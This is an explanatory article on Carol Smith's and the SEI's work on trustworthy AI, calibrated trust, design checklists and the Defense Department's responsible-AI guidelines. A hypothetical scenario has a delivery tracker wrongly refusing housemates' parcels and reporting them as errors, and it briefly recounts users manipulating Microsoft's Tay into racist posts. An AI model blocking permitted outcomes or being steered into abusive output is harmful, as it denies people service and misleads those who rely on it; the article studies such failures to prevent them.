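# Carol Smith and the Software Engineering Institute on trustworthy AI and human-machine teaming

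## Who Carol Smith and the SEI are, and what they mean by trustworthy AI

Carol J. Smith is a researcher in human-machine interaction at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research center that Carnegie Mellon University runs in Pittsburgh for the US Department of Defense. She studies what people expect of the AI systems they work with, how they find out where those systems fail, and who is responsible for the outcome. In 2019 she published a framework for teams that build such systems, and SEI published a checklist to go with it. Since then she has helped write guidelines for defense AI projects, and SEI has opened a center for measuring trust. All of this work addresses the problem of how people can rely on an AI system as much as its abilities warrant and no more, which they can do only if the system is designed to let them judge those abilities.

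### The institute and its sponsor

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) is a federally funded research and development center. According to its *Work with Us* page, such a center is a nonprofit public-private partnership that does research for the US government, and SEI's role is to meet software needs that neither the Defense Department's own laboratories nor private ones cover. The institute dates from 1984. The Pentagon's research and engineering office sponsors it, and an Air Force center at Hanscom Air Force Base administers the contract. Other federal agencies can also hire SEI, but only through the Air Force contract.

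The Defense Department extended that contract in 2020 for five years, at a value of up to $2.7 billion, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Contract Renewed by Department of Defense*. That amount covers all of SEI's work, most of which has nothing to do with trust in AI. In June 2025 the department renewed the contract for another five years. SEI is known for the Capability Maturity Model Integration, a scheme for assessing how mature an organization's software process is, and for its response to the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission*, the announcement of the 2025 renewal, lists AI engineering alongside these achievements. SEI's director, Paul Nielsen, announced in February 2026 that he would step down, according to the notes for the Software Engineering Institute's *Leadership Legacy and the Power of Mentors*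 podcast.

SEI calls its research "objective and independent", and Smith's slides carry a notice that her views are not an official government position. But the department that sponsors SEI also buys and uses the kind of system Smith writes about. That gives her unusually direct access to the people who might apply her methods, but it is also a reason to want evidence from outside SEI before concluding that the methods work.

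### Why it employs user-experience researchers

User-experience research is the study of how people use a product, through interviews, observation and trials of early prototypes. The SEI, a defense software institute, pays for it partly because machine learning differs from older software. Matt Gaston, then director of SEI's AI Division, explained the difference in a talk to a national security workshop. A programmer gives traditional software explicit instructions, and an engineer can take the program apart to see why it did what it did. A machine-learning system picks up its behavior from data, and Gaston (2021), in *The Beginnings of AI Engineering*, called the result opaque and unpredictable. An operator cannot consult a specification to find out what such a system will do next, so much depends on what the operator has come to expect.

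Gaston also pointed to a database of 74 AI incidents, which sorts their causes into three kinds of failure. Robustness failures come from changes in the system's surroundings or inputs. In a specification failure, the system's behavior departs from what its designer or operator intended. In an assurance failure, nobody could adequately monitor or control the system while it ran. The definitions of the last two refer to people, and better accuracy on a test set would not necessarily have prevented these failures.

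Another risk is that nobody uses the AI system. The Software Engineering Institute (2021) cited estimates that around 85% of AI projects never get from concept to implementation. Its announcement gave no source for the figure and didn't say how many of those projects failed because of their users, so the figure is weak support for hiring user researchers in particular. The Software Engineering Institute (2023) made a more direct argument about users in the notes to a podcast with Smith, saying that an AI system's ability to partner with a software engineer, doctor or soldier depends on whether that person trusts it to work as promised.

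In military settings, both kinds of error can kill people. *Building Trust in Human Machine Teams*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center on security and technology, lists accidents, friendly fire and unintended harm to civilians among the risks of trusting a system too much or too little. "Warfighter trust" is one of six tenets in the Pentagon's June 2022 strategy for responsible AI. Smith (2022), in *DoD Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, summarized the goal as making operators familiar enough with the technology to reach "justified confidence" in it.

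Smith came to this work from other industries. According to figshare's *Carol Smith* profile, she has done user-experience research since 2001 and worked on AI systems since 2015, and her subjects have included autonomous vehicles. By April 2020 she was a senior research scientist in the SEI's Emerging Technology Center, where she worked on how humans and machines "can better collaborate to solve important problems" (Software Engineering Institute, 2020). She also teaches at Carnegie Mellon's Human-Computer Interaction Institute.

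By 2024 Smith was a principal research scientist and head of the Trust Lab, a team in the SEI's AI Division that studies how to make AI systems trustworthy. Her slides for a conference keynote that year list both titles, as does the IA Conference's *Carol J. Smith* speaker page. The page is undated but mentions her co-chairing the 2023 conference. Neither source shows whether she still held the post in late 2026.

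### Teaming, trust and trustworthiness

Human-machine teaming means arranging work so that people and an AI system share a task, with the responsibilities of each defined. One scenario in Smith's *Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI* (2022) is a semi-autonomous car that has to avoid an obstruction in the road. She breaks the episode into steps such as identifying, instructing, acting, explaining, handing off and, at the end, learning. For each step, a designer has to decide whether the car or the driver does it and how the other finds out. Smith borrows two tests of a good machine teammate from the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods: how observable its behavior is, and how easily a person can direct it, "even (or especially)" when things are busy or unfamiliar.

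Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on a system, whether or not the system deserves it. In *Letting Go of the Numbers*, Smith calls trust "complex, transient, and personal" and concludes that it is hard to measure. Two operators can trust the same tool to different degrees because one had a bad experience with its predecessor, and either may feel differently next month.

Trustworthiness would justify the reliance. For Smith, a trustworthy system needs evidence that it is dependable in the context where people use it, and a user who is aware of its capabilities during use. She argues that this can be measured. Trustworthiness on her account depends on the setting, so asking whether a model is trustworthy in general is not very useful. In one talk she asks whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable, and in another whether the user of a system will be a scientist or a grocer. Software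 that classifies tomatoes as fruit would suit a botanist but not a grocer, with no change in its accuracy.

Smith requires that users be aware of a system's capabilities, so a very accurate system falls short of her standard if its users have no idea where it breaks down, although many engineers would call it trustworthy. She therefore wants measurements that go beyond error rates. *Letting Go of the Numbers* (Smith, 2024), the slides for her keynote, lists fairness, likelihood of failure, explainability, usability and actual usage. She gives the example of an overnight flight from the United States to Rome. The plane landed more than twenty minutes early and burned less fuel, so every number improved, but the passengers got a late meal, less sleep and an uncomfortable night.

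SEI has not always distinguished between the two terms. A September 2023 webcast announcement described trustworthiness as "dependent on end users' confidence" in the system (Software Engineering Institute, 2023). Taken literally, that would let a system become more trustworthy by being more persuasive. The announcement then ties this confidence to evidence of what the system can do, which is probably the intended meaning, but Smith's later wording is safer to use.

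Calibrated trust, which joins the two ideas, is trust that matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. Smith takes the scheme from the human-factors researchers Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee, who say that too much trust may lead to misuse and too little to disuse. A driver whose car has steered itself through a month of highway commuting without trouble trusts it too much if they start reading messages at the wheel, because the car might then meet roadworks it cannot handle. An analyst who re-sorts every image by hand after a reliable tool has sorted them trusts the tool too little, so it saves no time and the office eventually drops it.

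Calibration has to be maintained because sensors degrade, the weather changes, adversaries tamper with data, and people get tired. Smith draws trust as a line that moves between overtrust and distrust as a person first experiences a system, works with it, and reaches a point where something changes. For that reason, she argues that trust should not be the default. She told UX Podcast that people reach the right level of trust when they see the right kind of evidence of how the system reaches its recommendations, understand what it can do in their context, and "also know what the edges are".

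Engineers also use "calibration" to describe classifiers, which is easy to confuse with the calibration of a user's trust. A classifier is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Smith's keynote has an example from her SEI colleague Eric Heim in which a vision system reports one detection with a confidence of 0.22 and another with 0.96. A person who sees those figures can decide where to look harder or when to bring in another sensor, but wrong figures will mislead anyone who relies on them. Even a calibrated classifier leaves the user's trust uncalibrated if nobody looks at its figures.

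### Human-centered AI as one of three pillars

Smith's work is part of a larger SEI effort called AI engineering, which aims to turn AI from a craft into a discipline with known practices, roughly as the institute did with software engineering in the 1980s. According to Gaston, a 2019 workshop on AI engineering for defense and national security produced the outline. It has three pillars. Scalable AI concerns the size, speed and complexity of real missions, including managing data and models across a large organization. Robust and secure AI concerns systems that keep working under uncertainty or attack, and testing whether they do. Human-centered AI concerns systems "designed with the goal of working with, and for, people".

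Gaston's case for going beyond accuracy suggests why one of the pillars is about people. He lists accuracy on the task as one of several things that builders must trade against each other, along with computing cost, risk, robustness and how well a person can interpret the output. The pillars overlap in practice. Gaston put the research on classifier confidence under "robust (and human-centered)", since a confidence figure is a technical property that is meant for people to act on.

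In June 2021 SEI published a white paper on each of the three pillars of AI engineering. The papers came out of a national initiative that SEI leads and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sponsors (Edwards, 2021, *Carnegie Mellon’s SEI Unveils White Papers on 3 Pillars of AI Engineering*). One of them, "Human-Centered AI" by Hollen Barmer and colleagues, has three focus areas.

The first is the context of use and how it changes. Designers have to understand where and for whom a system will work, and both the system and its users need a way to detect when those conditions change. The paper poses this as questions about how the human and the AI learn that the context has changed, how they stay clear about what the operation is for, and how they adapt. Smith's keynote uses the example of the spotted lanternfly, an insect that looks quite different at different stages of its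 life. Anyone building a recognizer for it needs to know which stages and locations the training images cover. A model trained only on images of winged adults will probably miss the young ones, and a test set with the same gap won't reveal the problem.

The second area is designing the teaming itself, which means developing tools, processes and practices to decide what the human-machine team will do and to help the team do it. Smith advises giving people the tasks they are better at, including judgment, recognizing bias, responding to change and taking context into account. She put "(still)" in the list's heading in 2022 and left the list unchanged in 2024. AI systems have improved quickly since then, so it would help a team to check whether each item holds for the system it is using.

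The third area, critical oversight, covers the "methods, mechanisms, and mindsets" that people need to question a system before and after its release. These include technical methods, such as continuous monitoring for bias or for drift between the data a system meets and the data it learned from, as well as team habits. In *Human-Centered AI*, a talk that shares the white paper's title, SEI colleagues Van Deusen and Dzombak (2021) recommended that a team agree on ethical standards early, partly because this gives its members explicit permission to ask who could be hurt. They also wanted teams to ask what happens if the AI system is not used, since the answer can lead them to drop a project before it starts.

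The white paper is closer to a research agenda than to a tested method. Rachel Dzombak, who led SEI's AI engineering work at the time, said all three papers "state the open questions we see in the field". Van Deusen and Dzombak listed several for the human-centered pillar. The technology keeps changing, and people will use it in conditions nobody can predict. Trust and transparency become harder as people and machines depend more closely on each other. Developers also still needed guidelines for how much oversight a system requires. Smith's framework predates the paper by almost two years, and much of what SEI published afterwards was an attempt to answer some of these questions.

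The main works, by date:

- 2019: Smith's framework, in the paper "Designing Trustworthy AI", and SEI's checklist, which turns the framework into statements for a team to discuss and agree on.
- June 2021: the white paper "Human-Centered AI".
- November 2021: the Responsible AI Guidelines of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. Smith and Alexandrea Van Deusen of SEI wrote them with three DIU authors.
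- March 2022: a study by Nikolas Martelaro, Smith and Tamara Zilovic of how AI teams might use hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways in which a system could cause harm.
- 2023: the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which SEI launched with the Pentagon's research and engineering office, its own sponsor.

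## Using the framework and checklist to design a system

In Smith's method, a team agrees on a set of ethics, works out what four themes require of its particular system, and then uses a checklist and some worst-case exercises to look for what it has missed. *Designing Trustworthy AI* (Smith, 2019) introduced the themes, and the slide deck *Engaging with Ethics to Make Trustworthy Experiences* (Smith, 2022) applied them to an imaginary product called SmartPackage.

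SmartPackage is a home delivery tracker that follows a consumer's online orders, sends an alert with images when a parcel arrives, and manages returns. It is meant to save people from worrying about their deliveries. Few people would expect such a product to hurt anyone, so it's a useful example of how a team can miss a problem.

### A diverse team and a shared set of ethics

In *Creating a Curious, Ethical, and Diverse AI Workforce*, Smith (2020) includes life experience, disability, social status and having been an outsider in her idea of diversity, along with gender and appearance. On a defense project, she wants military personnel, civilians, academics and contractors on the team, with direct access to experts who know the setting. She also wants teams to include "curiosity experts", her term for user researchers, psychologists, designers and others who study what people need and do.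 She argues that people with similar educations and views of the world tend to miss the same things, and may not realize it until too late.

People this different may also disagree about what the system should do. Smith recommends a shared set of technology ethics, which guides a software team roughly as a medical code guides doctors. Her slides use the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, which the Université de Montréal published in 2018. Its ten principles are well-being, respect for autonomy, protection of privacy and intimacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity and inclusion, prudence, responsibility, and sustainable development. A team can choose another set. Smith also mentions the code of the Association for Computing Machinery and the Defense Department's five principles of February 2020, under which AI should be responsible,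 equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

The privacy principle clearly applies to SmartPackage's camera, which photographs people's doorsteps, but it doesn't specify what the camera may record. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) cites a review by Hagendorff, which found that AI ethics codes generally lacked technical detail, had nothing to reinforce them, and had little influence on individual developers' decisions. Smith agrees that adopting a code is not enough, so she also has a framework.

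Smith's case for diverse teams needs more support than she gives it. On one slide, she states that such teams focus more on facts, process them more carefully and are more innovative. She cites an article by David Rock and Heidi Grant in *Harvard Business Review*, a management magazine, and doesn't cite any experiment directly. The slide gives no figures and doesn't specify what the teams were doing. The framework also depends heavily on imagining harms that nobody has reported yet, which is a different skill from handling facts well.

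Smith writes in her article that bringing in one or two people who differ from the majority does little to reduce groupthink, because the others will dismiss their experience. A more modest argument for diversity seems safer to me than the one on the slide. Somebody who shares an address with three other adults is more likely to ask what SmartPackage will do with their parcels, though that helps only if the rest of the team listens.

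### What the four themes require

In the 2019 paper, Smith wanted AI systems to be "accountable, de-risked, respectful, secure, honest, and usable". By the time of her podcast interview with O'Neill (2020), *What Can Carol Smith’s Ethical AI Work at the DoD Teach Us*, she had grouped these qualities under four headings and replaced "de-risked" with "cognizant of speculative risks and benefits". The new wording is clumsier but more accurate, since a team that looks for risks still cannot remove them all.

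Under "accountable to humans", people keep ultimate control of the system and can monitor its risks. A human takes responsibility for any final decision that affects a person's life, quality of life, health or reputation. Any significant decision the system makes must come with an explanation, and people must be able to override, appeal and reverse it. The team must also define which responsibilities belong to the system and which to people.

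In the SmartPackage example, Smith gives the consumer control over notifications and what the camera captures. She lists other jobs that either the consumer or the software could do, such as adding new purchases, adding new vendors and deciding when to send an alert. These seemingly minor product choices can commit the team to harder ones. For example, if the software adds purchases by itself, it needs a way to identify whose they are.

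Being cognizant of speculative risks and benefits means listing malicious uses, good uses and unintended consequences. The team then plans its response by deciding who can report a problem and to whom, whether someone can turn the system off, and who needs to know if they do. Smith's essay *Intentionally Ethical AI Experiences* gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages in 2016 after Twitter users trained it to. She thinks Microsoft's team had not anticipated such users and so had no plan for them.

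The same essay raises the question of who loses service when a system is turned off. A household that turned off SmartPackage would lose its alerts and have to manage its own returns, which would be tolerable as long as the parcels still arrived.

"Respectful and secure" covers fairness, accessibility and inclusion, along with privacy, reliability and security that users can understand. For SmartPackage, Smith asks mostly about data. She asks who can see the shipments and their contents, who can see the images and the address and what they use them for, and how the company protects names and other personal details. In her later 2022 slides, Smith added that a system should collect only the data it needs.

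Those slides also changed the goal of transparency under "honest and usable." In January 2022 the goal was to engender trust, and later that year it was to engender *calibrated* trust. A team could meet the earlier goal by making users more confident than they should be. Smith also wants a system to identify itself as AI, and its makers to state its limits and "overcommunicate" about problems. She doesn't apply this theme to SmartPackage, but an obvious application would be to tell buyers what kind of household it suits.

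### The checklist and the worst cases

After working out the themes, the team discusses the statements in SEI's checklist. Smith describes the checklist as bridging the gap between "do no harm" and reality, and recommends using it with the team's chosen ethics. She told O'Neill that it helps people frame conversations about when control passes between human and machine, where the data comes from, and how to show users the system's biases and limitations. Her slides add blunter questions, including who could be hurt, what lines the system won't cross, and how the system shifts power.

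O'Neill asked whether a team could skip most of this work for a harmless internal tool. Smith thought a first check was a reasonable way to decide, as long as the team considered the worst cases thoroughly. Projects that deal with the public, personal information or an area with known bias, such as mortgages, need much more work. SmartPackage would need that extra work because it holds addresses and photographs of people's homes.

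For the worst cases, Smith borrows two exercises. Abusability testing, which she credits to Dan Brown, has a group imagine how people could misuse a system and who would suffer, with particular attention to people whom society already marginalizes. In the other exercise, from Casey Fiesler, the group invents an episode of *Black Mirror*, the British television series about technology going wrong. Smith's version starts with a technology's benefits and vulnerabilities, moves on to an abuse scenario and ends with the episode. She supplies prompts for groups that get stuck:

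- What happens if the electricity goes out, or there is no WiFi or cellular signal?
- What if someone has hacked the system?
- Is there a back door?
- How do people find out the system's status?

The abusability example begins with a new feature that lets SmartPackage report delivery problems. Smith has the team ask what limits the feature has and how someone could abuse it. Her *Black Mirror* episode shows how the feature could do damage even if no one abuses it. The designers planned for individual users, but several people in one household receive packages. SmartPackage starts to refuse deliveries for the other members and reports them to the carriers as errors. Smith's slide ends with "And then…", leaving the group to continue the story.

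The failure is worth examining against the themes, although Smith's slides don't do so. Refusing a parcel is surely a significant decision, yet it is missing from her list of things the consumer can control. The housemate has the most reason to appeal but may not have an account, and the decision is hard to reverse once the driver has left with the parcel. A cautious team might therefore not let the software refuse anything, and have it ask a person before it reports an error.

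Another fix would be to register everyone who lives at the address, but SmartPackage would then collect more personal data, possibly about people who never agreed to use it. Smith wants systems to collect only what they need. The team would have to choose between the two fixes, and her slides include no rule for settling such conflicts.

In Smith's 2019 account, usability testing can help determine whether people understand how an AI system works. A SmartPackage team could show a prototype to people in shared homes and ask what they expect to happen when a housemate's parcel arrives. If they expect the system to accept a parcel that it would refuse, the team has found the problem before carriers encounter it.

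### The evidence behind the framework

Smith built the framework from a review of existing ethics codes and of good practice in software development and human-computer interaction. That is a sensible way to collect things a team should think about, but it isn't an experiment, so we can't learn from it whether teams that use the framework build safer systems than teams that don't.

McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) wrote the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* for MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. They started from research on how people work with automation. According to the guide's abstract, the literature search dates from 2016–17, well before today's AI agents. The search produced general requirements under ten themes. One is observability, which means the operator can see what the system is doing and what its recommendations are based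 on. Another is directability, which means the operator can redirect the system, stop it or take over.

MITRE's procedure is also more specific about whom to interview. A team interviews people who do the job for about 90 minutes each, codes the notes and then writes requirements for its own system. The guide sets a minimum of three to five experts for each role, so a system for a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager would need at least nine interviews.

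An engineer who doubts one of MITRE's themes can look up the several pieces of applied research behind it, which is an advantage over Smith's framework. But support for the separate requirements doesn't show that the whole procedure works. McDermott and colleagues themselves note that designers of operational systems rarely use the published guidance on teaming.

The guide's themes also center on the operator, whereas Smith asks about anyone the system could hurt. A SmartPackage team could follow MITRE's procedure, interview only account holders, and never hear from a housemate. The team would cover more by using Smith's questions to decide whom to interview and MITRE's method to interview them than by using either alone.

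### Whether teams would use it properly

Even a good method fails if nobody has time for it, a problem Martelaro and colleagues looked into by interviewing eight people about hazard analysis. Four worked in industry, three were consultants and one taught AI software engineering. Each interview lasted 30 minutes. The researchers had approached 37 people through personal connections and referrals, and they suspect that worries about liability kept the number of participants down. Two participants asked to see the questions in advance so they could get approval to talk.

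All eight participants thought it was important to consider risks, but only one described a formal process that the company tracked. Formal methods were mostly used in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, companies had little incentive to look for hazards, and some avoided looking because a documented hazard could make them culpable. Teams kept their records in spreadsheets. One participant had tried a new method at a company, which liked the thinking it prompted but found it too complicated for the team's schedule.

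The interviews are also relevant to Smith's hopes for diverse teams. One participant said that colleagues usually left a designer out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Smith wants people like him in these discussions, but hiring him had not been enough to get him included. More encouragingly, another participant's former employer paid a bonus to staff who reported a potential failure that later occurred.

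These findings are preliminary and come from a small group of participants who were probably more interested in safety than most engineers. The interview guide has no question about Smith's checklist. The study is better evidence of the obstacles such a checklist would face than of how well it would overcome them.

The most useful evidence on checklists comes from Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. They worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a checklist for fairness in AI. They began with 14 interviews, then held two rounds of workshops in which participants marked items as easy or difficult, suggested changes and reacted to storyboards of a team using the checklist. The researchers revised the checklist after each round.

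Participants told Madaio and colleagues that fairness work mostly depended on a few committed individuals, who risked their reputations and perhaps their careers by slowing a product down. One called themselves the "annoying squeaky wheel". A checklist could help such people by making their concerns a routine part of the process rather than a personal complaint. The researchers point to a similar effect in medicine, where nurses felt more able to speak up after hospitals introduced surgical checklists.

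Several participants worried that a team would instead tick the boxes and believe it had dealt with fairness. One recalled that people had treated software security checklists this way and said "they were not good." Another warned that a numerical target would be easy to game. In aviation, pilots skipped checklist items or bundled them together when they thought other checks covered them, and checklist misuse contributed to a series of airline crashes in the 1980s.

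Madaio and colleagues worded their checklist items to start discussions, using verbs such as "scrutinize" and setting no pass marks. They compare this to structural engineering, where checklists are used to confirm that the right people have met and talked about the risks. SEI's checklist has the same purpose, so it should avoid some of the problems with yes-or-no lists. A hurried team could still agree to every statement without much discussion. Little research has examined whether the structural engineering checklists work, and Madaio and colleagues had not yet run pilot studies of their own.

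Two of their findings could change how a team uses Smith's method. Participants found it especially hard to get input from the different people a system affects, often because they lacked resources or suitable research methods. In SmartPackage those people include the housemates, so the team would need to set aside time and money to find them. Participants also wanted a checklist that followed the stages of their work, with items placed where development already paused. Smith arranged her framework by theme, so each team has to decide when to raise each topic. The SmartPackage team could ask who lives at the address while defining its users, and hold the abusability session before building the reporting feature. The later DIU guidelines come with worksheets for each phase of a project.

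## Taking a defense AI project through planning, development and deployment

After a team agrees on what its system should and shouldn't do, it still has to write that into a contract. In November 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) published guidelines for doing this on its own AI projects. They come with three worksheets, for planning, development and deployment, which connect a project to the five ethical principles the Defense Department adopted in February 2020.

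### The five principles and the gap DIU had to fill

Smith gives the full wording of the principles in her 2022 slides. In brief:

- **Responsible:** personnel use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias".
- **Traceable:** the relevant people have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it came about, with methods, data sources and documentation that someone can audit.
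- **Reliable:** each AI capability has "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
- **Governable:** the department designs AI to do its intended job and to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can switch off a deployed system that misbehaves.

Vendors wanted to know what the five principles required of them. A company could agree with all five and still not know what to deliver, how many steps against bias were enough, or who decided what level of care was appropriate. Jared Dunnmon, then DIU's technical director for AI, told Federal News Network that there was "a wide gap" between stating the principles and acting on them in a given program.

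DIU needed an answer early in each project because of how it buys technology. It publishes a short description of a military need, takes bids and signs a contract with a company within months. The company then has one to two years to meet the military partner's criteria for success. If it does, the Defense Department can buy the product more widely.

Breaking Defense links DIU's report to the fiscal 2021 defense authorization act, in which Congress required the Defense Department to have enough expertise to ensure that its AI is "ethically and reasonably developed".

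Vergun reports in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'* that DIU spent 18 months on the guidelines. It worked with Smith and Van Deusen at SEI, consulted companies, academics and officials, and tried out drafts on real projects. Smith's slides list a report, guidelines, worksheets and workshops as the products of SEI's work with DIU.

Neither account credits a particular question to Smith or Van Deusen. But the questions about who could be hurt resemble those in Smith's 2019 framework, so she probably influenced them.

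### Planning

DIU's workshop materials include a practice project about pizza delivery drones. The project works well for practice because everyone understands the job and a falling drone could injure a bystander. The sample answers below are illustrations and don't come from DIU.

The vendor, the military partner that wants the system, and DIU's program manager share the worksheets. They start with the task, asking what goes into the system and what comes out, how they will measure its performance, and how people do the job now.

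A good answer is more specific than "AI will deliver pizzas faster." In it, the vendor explains that the software uses a map, the weather and camera images to choose a route and a landing spot. The goal is to deliver 95% of orders within 30 minutes without a remote pilot taking over. The pizzeria, which stands in for the military partner, adds that its drivers currently deliver 80% in that time.

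Without that last figure, nobody can tell whether the drones are worth the money. Dunnmon said that some people had looked at what it takes to maintain an AI system and doubted that it was worth it, and that DIU replied that they might be right. He didn't say how many people had these doubts, but his account suggests that the planning questions can change a decision.

DIU also asks where the data comes from and why the team thinks it is relevant. A vendor who replies "We have millions of proprietary images" has answered neither question. A better vendor would say who took the pictures, when and where, and admit that they all show suburban gardens in summer. The team would then know to collect more varied images before flying over a city or in snow.

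The planning stage also includes a risk assessment, and DIU wants a deliberate effort to identify users, other stakeholders and possible harms. A useful answer from a drone vendor would cover pedestrians and neighbors as well as customers, estimate how likely and serious each harm is, and propose a response, such as avoiding the school when classes end. This would be more useful than an answer that the risk is low because the drones are light, which a vendor might otherwise write.

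### Development

Once the vendor has something to test, its engineers have to answer most of the questions. DIU has asked vendors how they check for unintended bias and which metrics they use in training. The Department of Defense's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire*, part of a later toolkit that builds on the worksheets, includes a related question about whether a specific person or role makes, tracks and certifies changes to the system during development.

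If the drone company reports only that its landing-spot detector is 97% accurate, the answer is weak even if it's true, because the detector might do much worse at dusk or over apartment buildings. The company should give separate results for those conditions.

It should also report how often the whole delivery works. If the route planner, the detector and the handover to a pilot each work 97% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three work on about 91% of flights (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97), so something goes wrong on roughly one flight in eleven even though each component looks good on its own.

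One of the two case studies in DIU's 2021 report, on countering foreign malign influence, involved the software company Quantifind. Its system uses public and commercially available information to map links between people and organizations, including criminals who hide their identities. It is meant to show analysts connections they would struggle to find by hand.

According to Quantifind's *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's "Ethical Principles for AI"*, the project showed that it is important to continually measure both the individual models and the whole system. The team also had to weigh the better performance of larger language models against the biases and irregular results they could introduce. In this kind of work, a biased model could link an innocent person to a criminal network.

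The other case was a health project with Google, Jenoptik and Enlitic as the technology providers. The worksheet questions apply easily to medicine. The baseline would be how well clinicians do the task without the software, and patients would be first on the list of people it could harm.

Quantifind was pleased with the process, and its co-founder John Stockton told Vergun that the guidelines could speed up adoption by exposing "potentially show-stopping issues" early. But the company wrote that the guidelines mirrored many of its existing practices. Its case is therefore decent evidence that a willing vendor can use the worksheets, though it is much weaker evidence that they would improve a careless vendor's work.

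Smith and Dunnmon made broader claims in a joint statement in Emerj's *The DIU's Responsible AI Guidelines*, writing that the work had accelerated programs and helped avoid bad outcomes. The statement includes no figures or comparison projects, and they had both worked on the guidelines.

### Deployment

Dunnmon described deployment as continuous work. The team keeps looking for harms, monitors what the model gets right and wrong, and checks whether the model's surroundings have changed enough to undermine the original assumptions. For the drones, a new power line or a wet autumn could be such a change.

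"The vendor will monitor performance continuously" doesn't commit anyone to a specific action. A good answer would name the person who reads the flight logs and the warning sign they look for, such as pilot takeovers doubling within a week. It would also state who can ground the fleet, how to restore the previous version of the software, and who pays for all this in the second year.

The military partner has to help answer these questions, because it will probably use the system after the prototype contract ends and, under the governable principle, must be able to switch it off.

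### What happened when 11 vendors tried it

Eleven vendors piloted the guidelines in 2022. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* is the best account of how the worksheets worked in practice, and it is more candid than the earlier publicity.

DIU roughly estimated that each worksheet would take 2 to 6 hours, so a vendor that completed all three stages would need 6 to 18 hours, which is very little for a project that lasts a year or more. But riskier projects could take considerably longer, and DIU didn't specify whether it was counting one person's time or a whole team's.

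The estimate also leaves out most of the government's effort. Each project had a DIU program manager and a technical expert, with support from a team of technical and ethics specialists. DIU called the demand for staff "considerable" and said it was fortunate to have the experts it did. An office without such people would probably get less from the same worksheets.

Several vendors' first answers were too short for DIU to judge whether the program complied. DIU recommended that program managers explain the level of effort up front and give examples. It also wanted the initial statement of work to include this effort so that vendors could plan and price it.

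Some vendors worried about trade secrets. One was reluctant to explain how it checked for bias, in case doing so revealed something about its algorithm. DIU promised to keep the answers confidential and to ask permission before sharing them, unless the law required disclosure. It also explained that it didn't need the source code, only a description of the metrics, and the vendor was satisfied.

The problems after deployment were harder to fix. In many cases the department lacked the staff and tools to monitor a vendor's system and relied on the vendor to do it. Customers rarely set aside money for this, and most vendors that reached this stage were slow or hesitant to share how they ran and updated their models. As far as DIU knew, nobody in the defense enterprise had yet audited a deployed AI system.

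This is a serious gap, since Dunnmon stressed that the checks must continue every day. A drone company could answer the planning questions very well and still fly its drones for a year without anyone outside the company checking the logs.

DIU noticed that companies with a solid grasp of responsible AI tended to perform better overall, and it suggested using this to choose between bidders. I wouldn't put much weight on the correlation, since there were only 11 vendors and no published figures. A well-run company would probably do well at both anyway.

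### Raising a problem without resolving it

DIU wrote that a successful process requires only that someone has raised and documented the issues, not that they "have been resolved". One objection is that the drone company could record that its detector misses people at dusk, get its worksheet accepted, and then fly at dusk.

DIU put discussion ahead of compliance because it wanted vendors to share weaknesses without fearing legal or contractual trouble. A vendor that could lose its contract by admitting a flaw may never tell the government about it. The hazard-analysis interviews that Smith worked on support this concern, because some companies avoided looking for hazards that could later make them culpable.

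This argument is strongest during planning, when there is still time to change the design. Just before deployment, somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, even with a record of the discussion. VentureBeat's *Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021) quotes a DIU spokesperson calling the guidelines "highly prescriptive". That seems a fair description of the questions, but the guidelines seem much less prescriptive about what must happen after a worrying answer.

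A project could keep the open discussion but require a named official to accept each unresolved risk in writing before launch. Vendors could still speak freely, and the official would have a reason to read the worksheet.

### From the worksheets to the Responsible AI Toolkit

The department's June 2022 strategy for responsible AI extended this work well beyond DIU. Its tenets are governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, a responsible AI ecosystem, and the AI workforce. The strategy set out 64 lines of effort under these tenets, which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office coordinates.

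One result was the Responsible AI Toolkit of 2023, a website with questions for each stage of a project and tools to help answer them. It incorporates DIU's guidelines and worksheets, according to slides in *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024) from CSIAC, a Defense Department information center. The department added a version for generative AI in December 2024.

*Impact Assessment / Harms Analysis Templates* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2023) introduces a project that SEI started for the AI office in August 2023. In *RAI Toolkit* (2023), Robinson and Hanna wrote an SEI exercise in which a team checks its plan and budget against the Toolkit.

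The guide to the Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* describes a process more structured than the worksheets. At the start, a team writes short "statements of concern" about risks and opportunities, decides how to measure each one, and tracks them until the system is in use. The drone team might write one about people under the flight path. For the governable principle, the guide suggests tools that estimate whether a system is competent to make a particular decision, for example by detecting inputs unlike its training data. A drone that recognized snow as unfamiliar could call a pilot.

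Two features address weaknesses in DIU's process. The team should deal with questions labeled "gate" before moving to the next stage. The acquisition questions in the Toolkit also cover whether the buyer and vendor have budgeted for continuous monitoring and retraining, which DIU's customers had rarely done.

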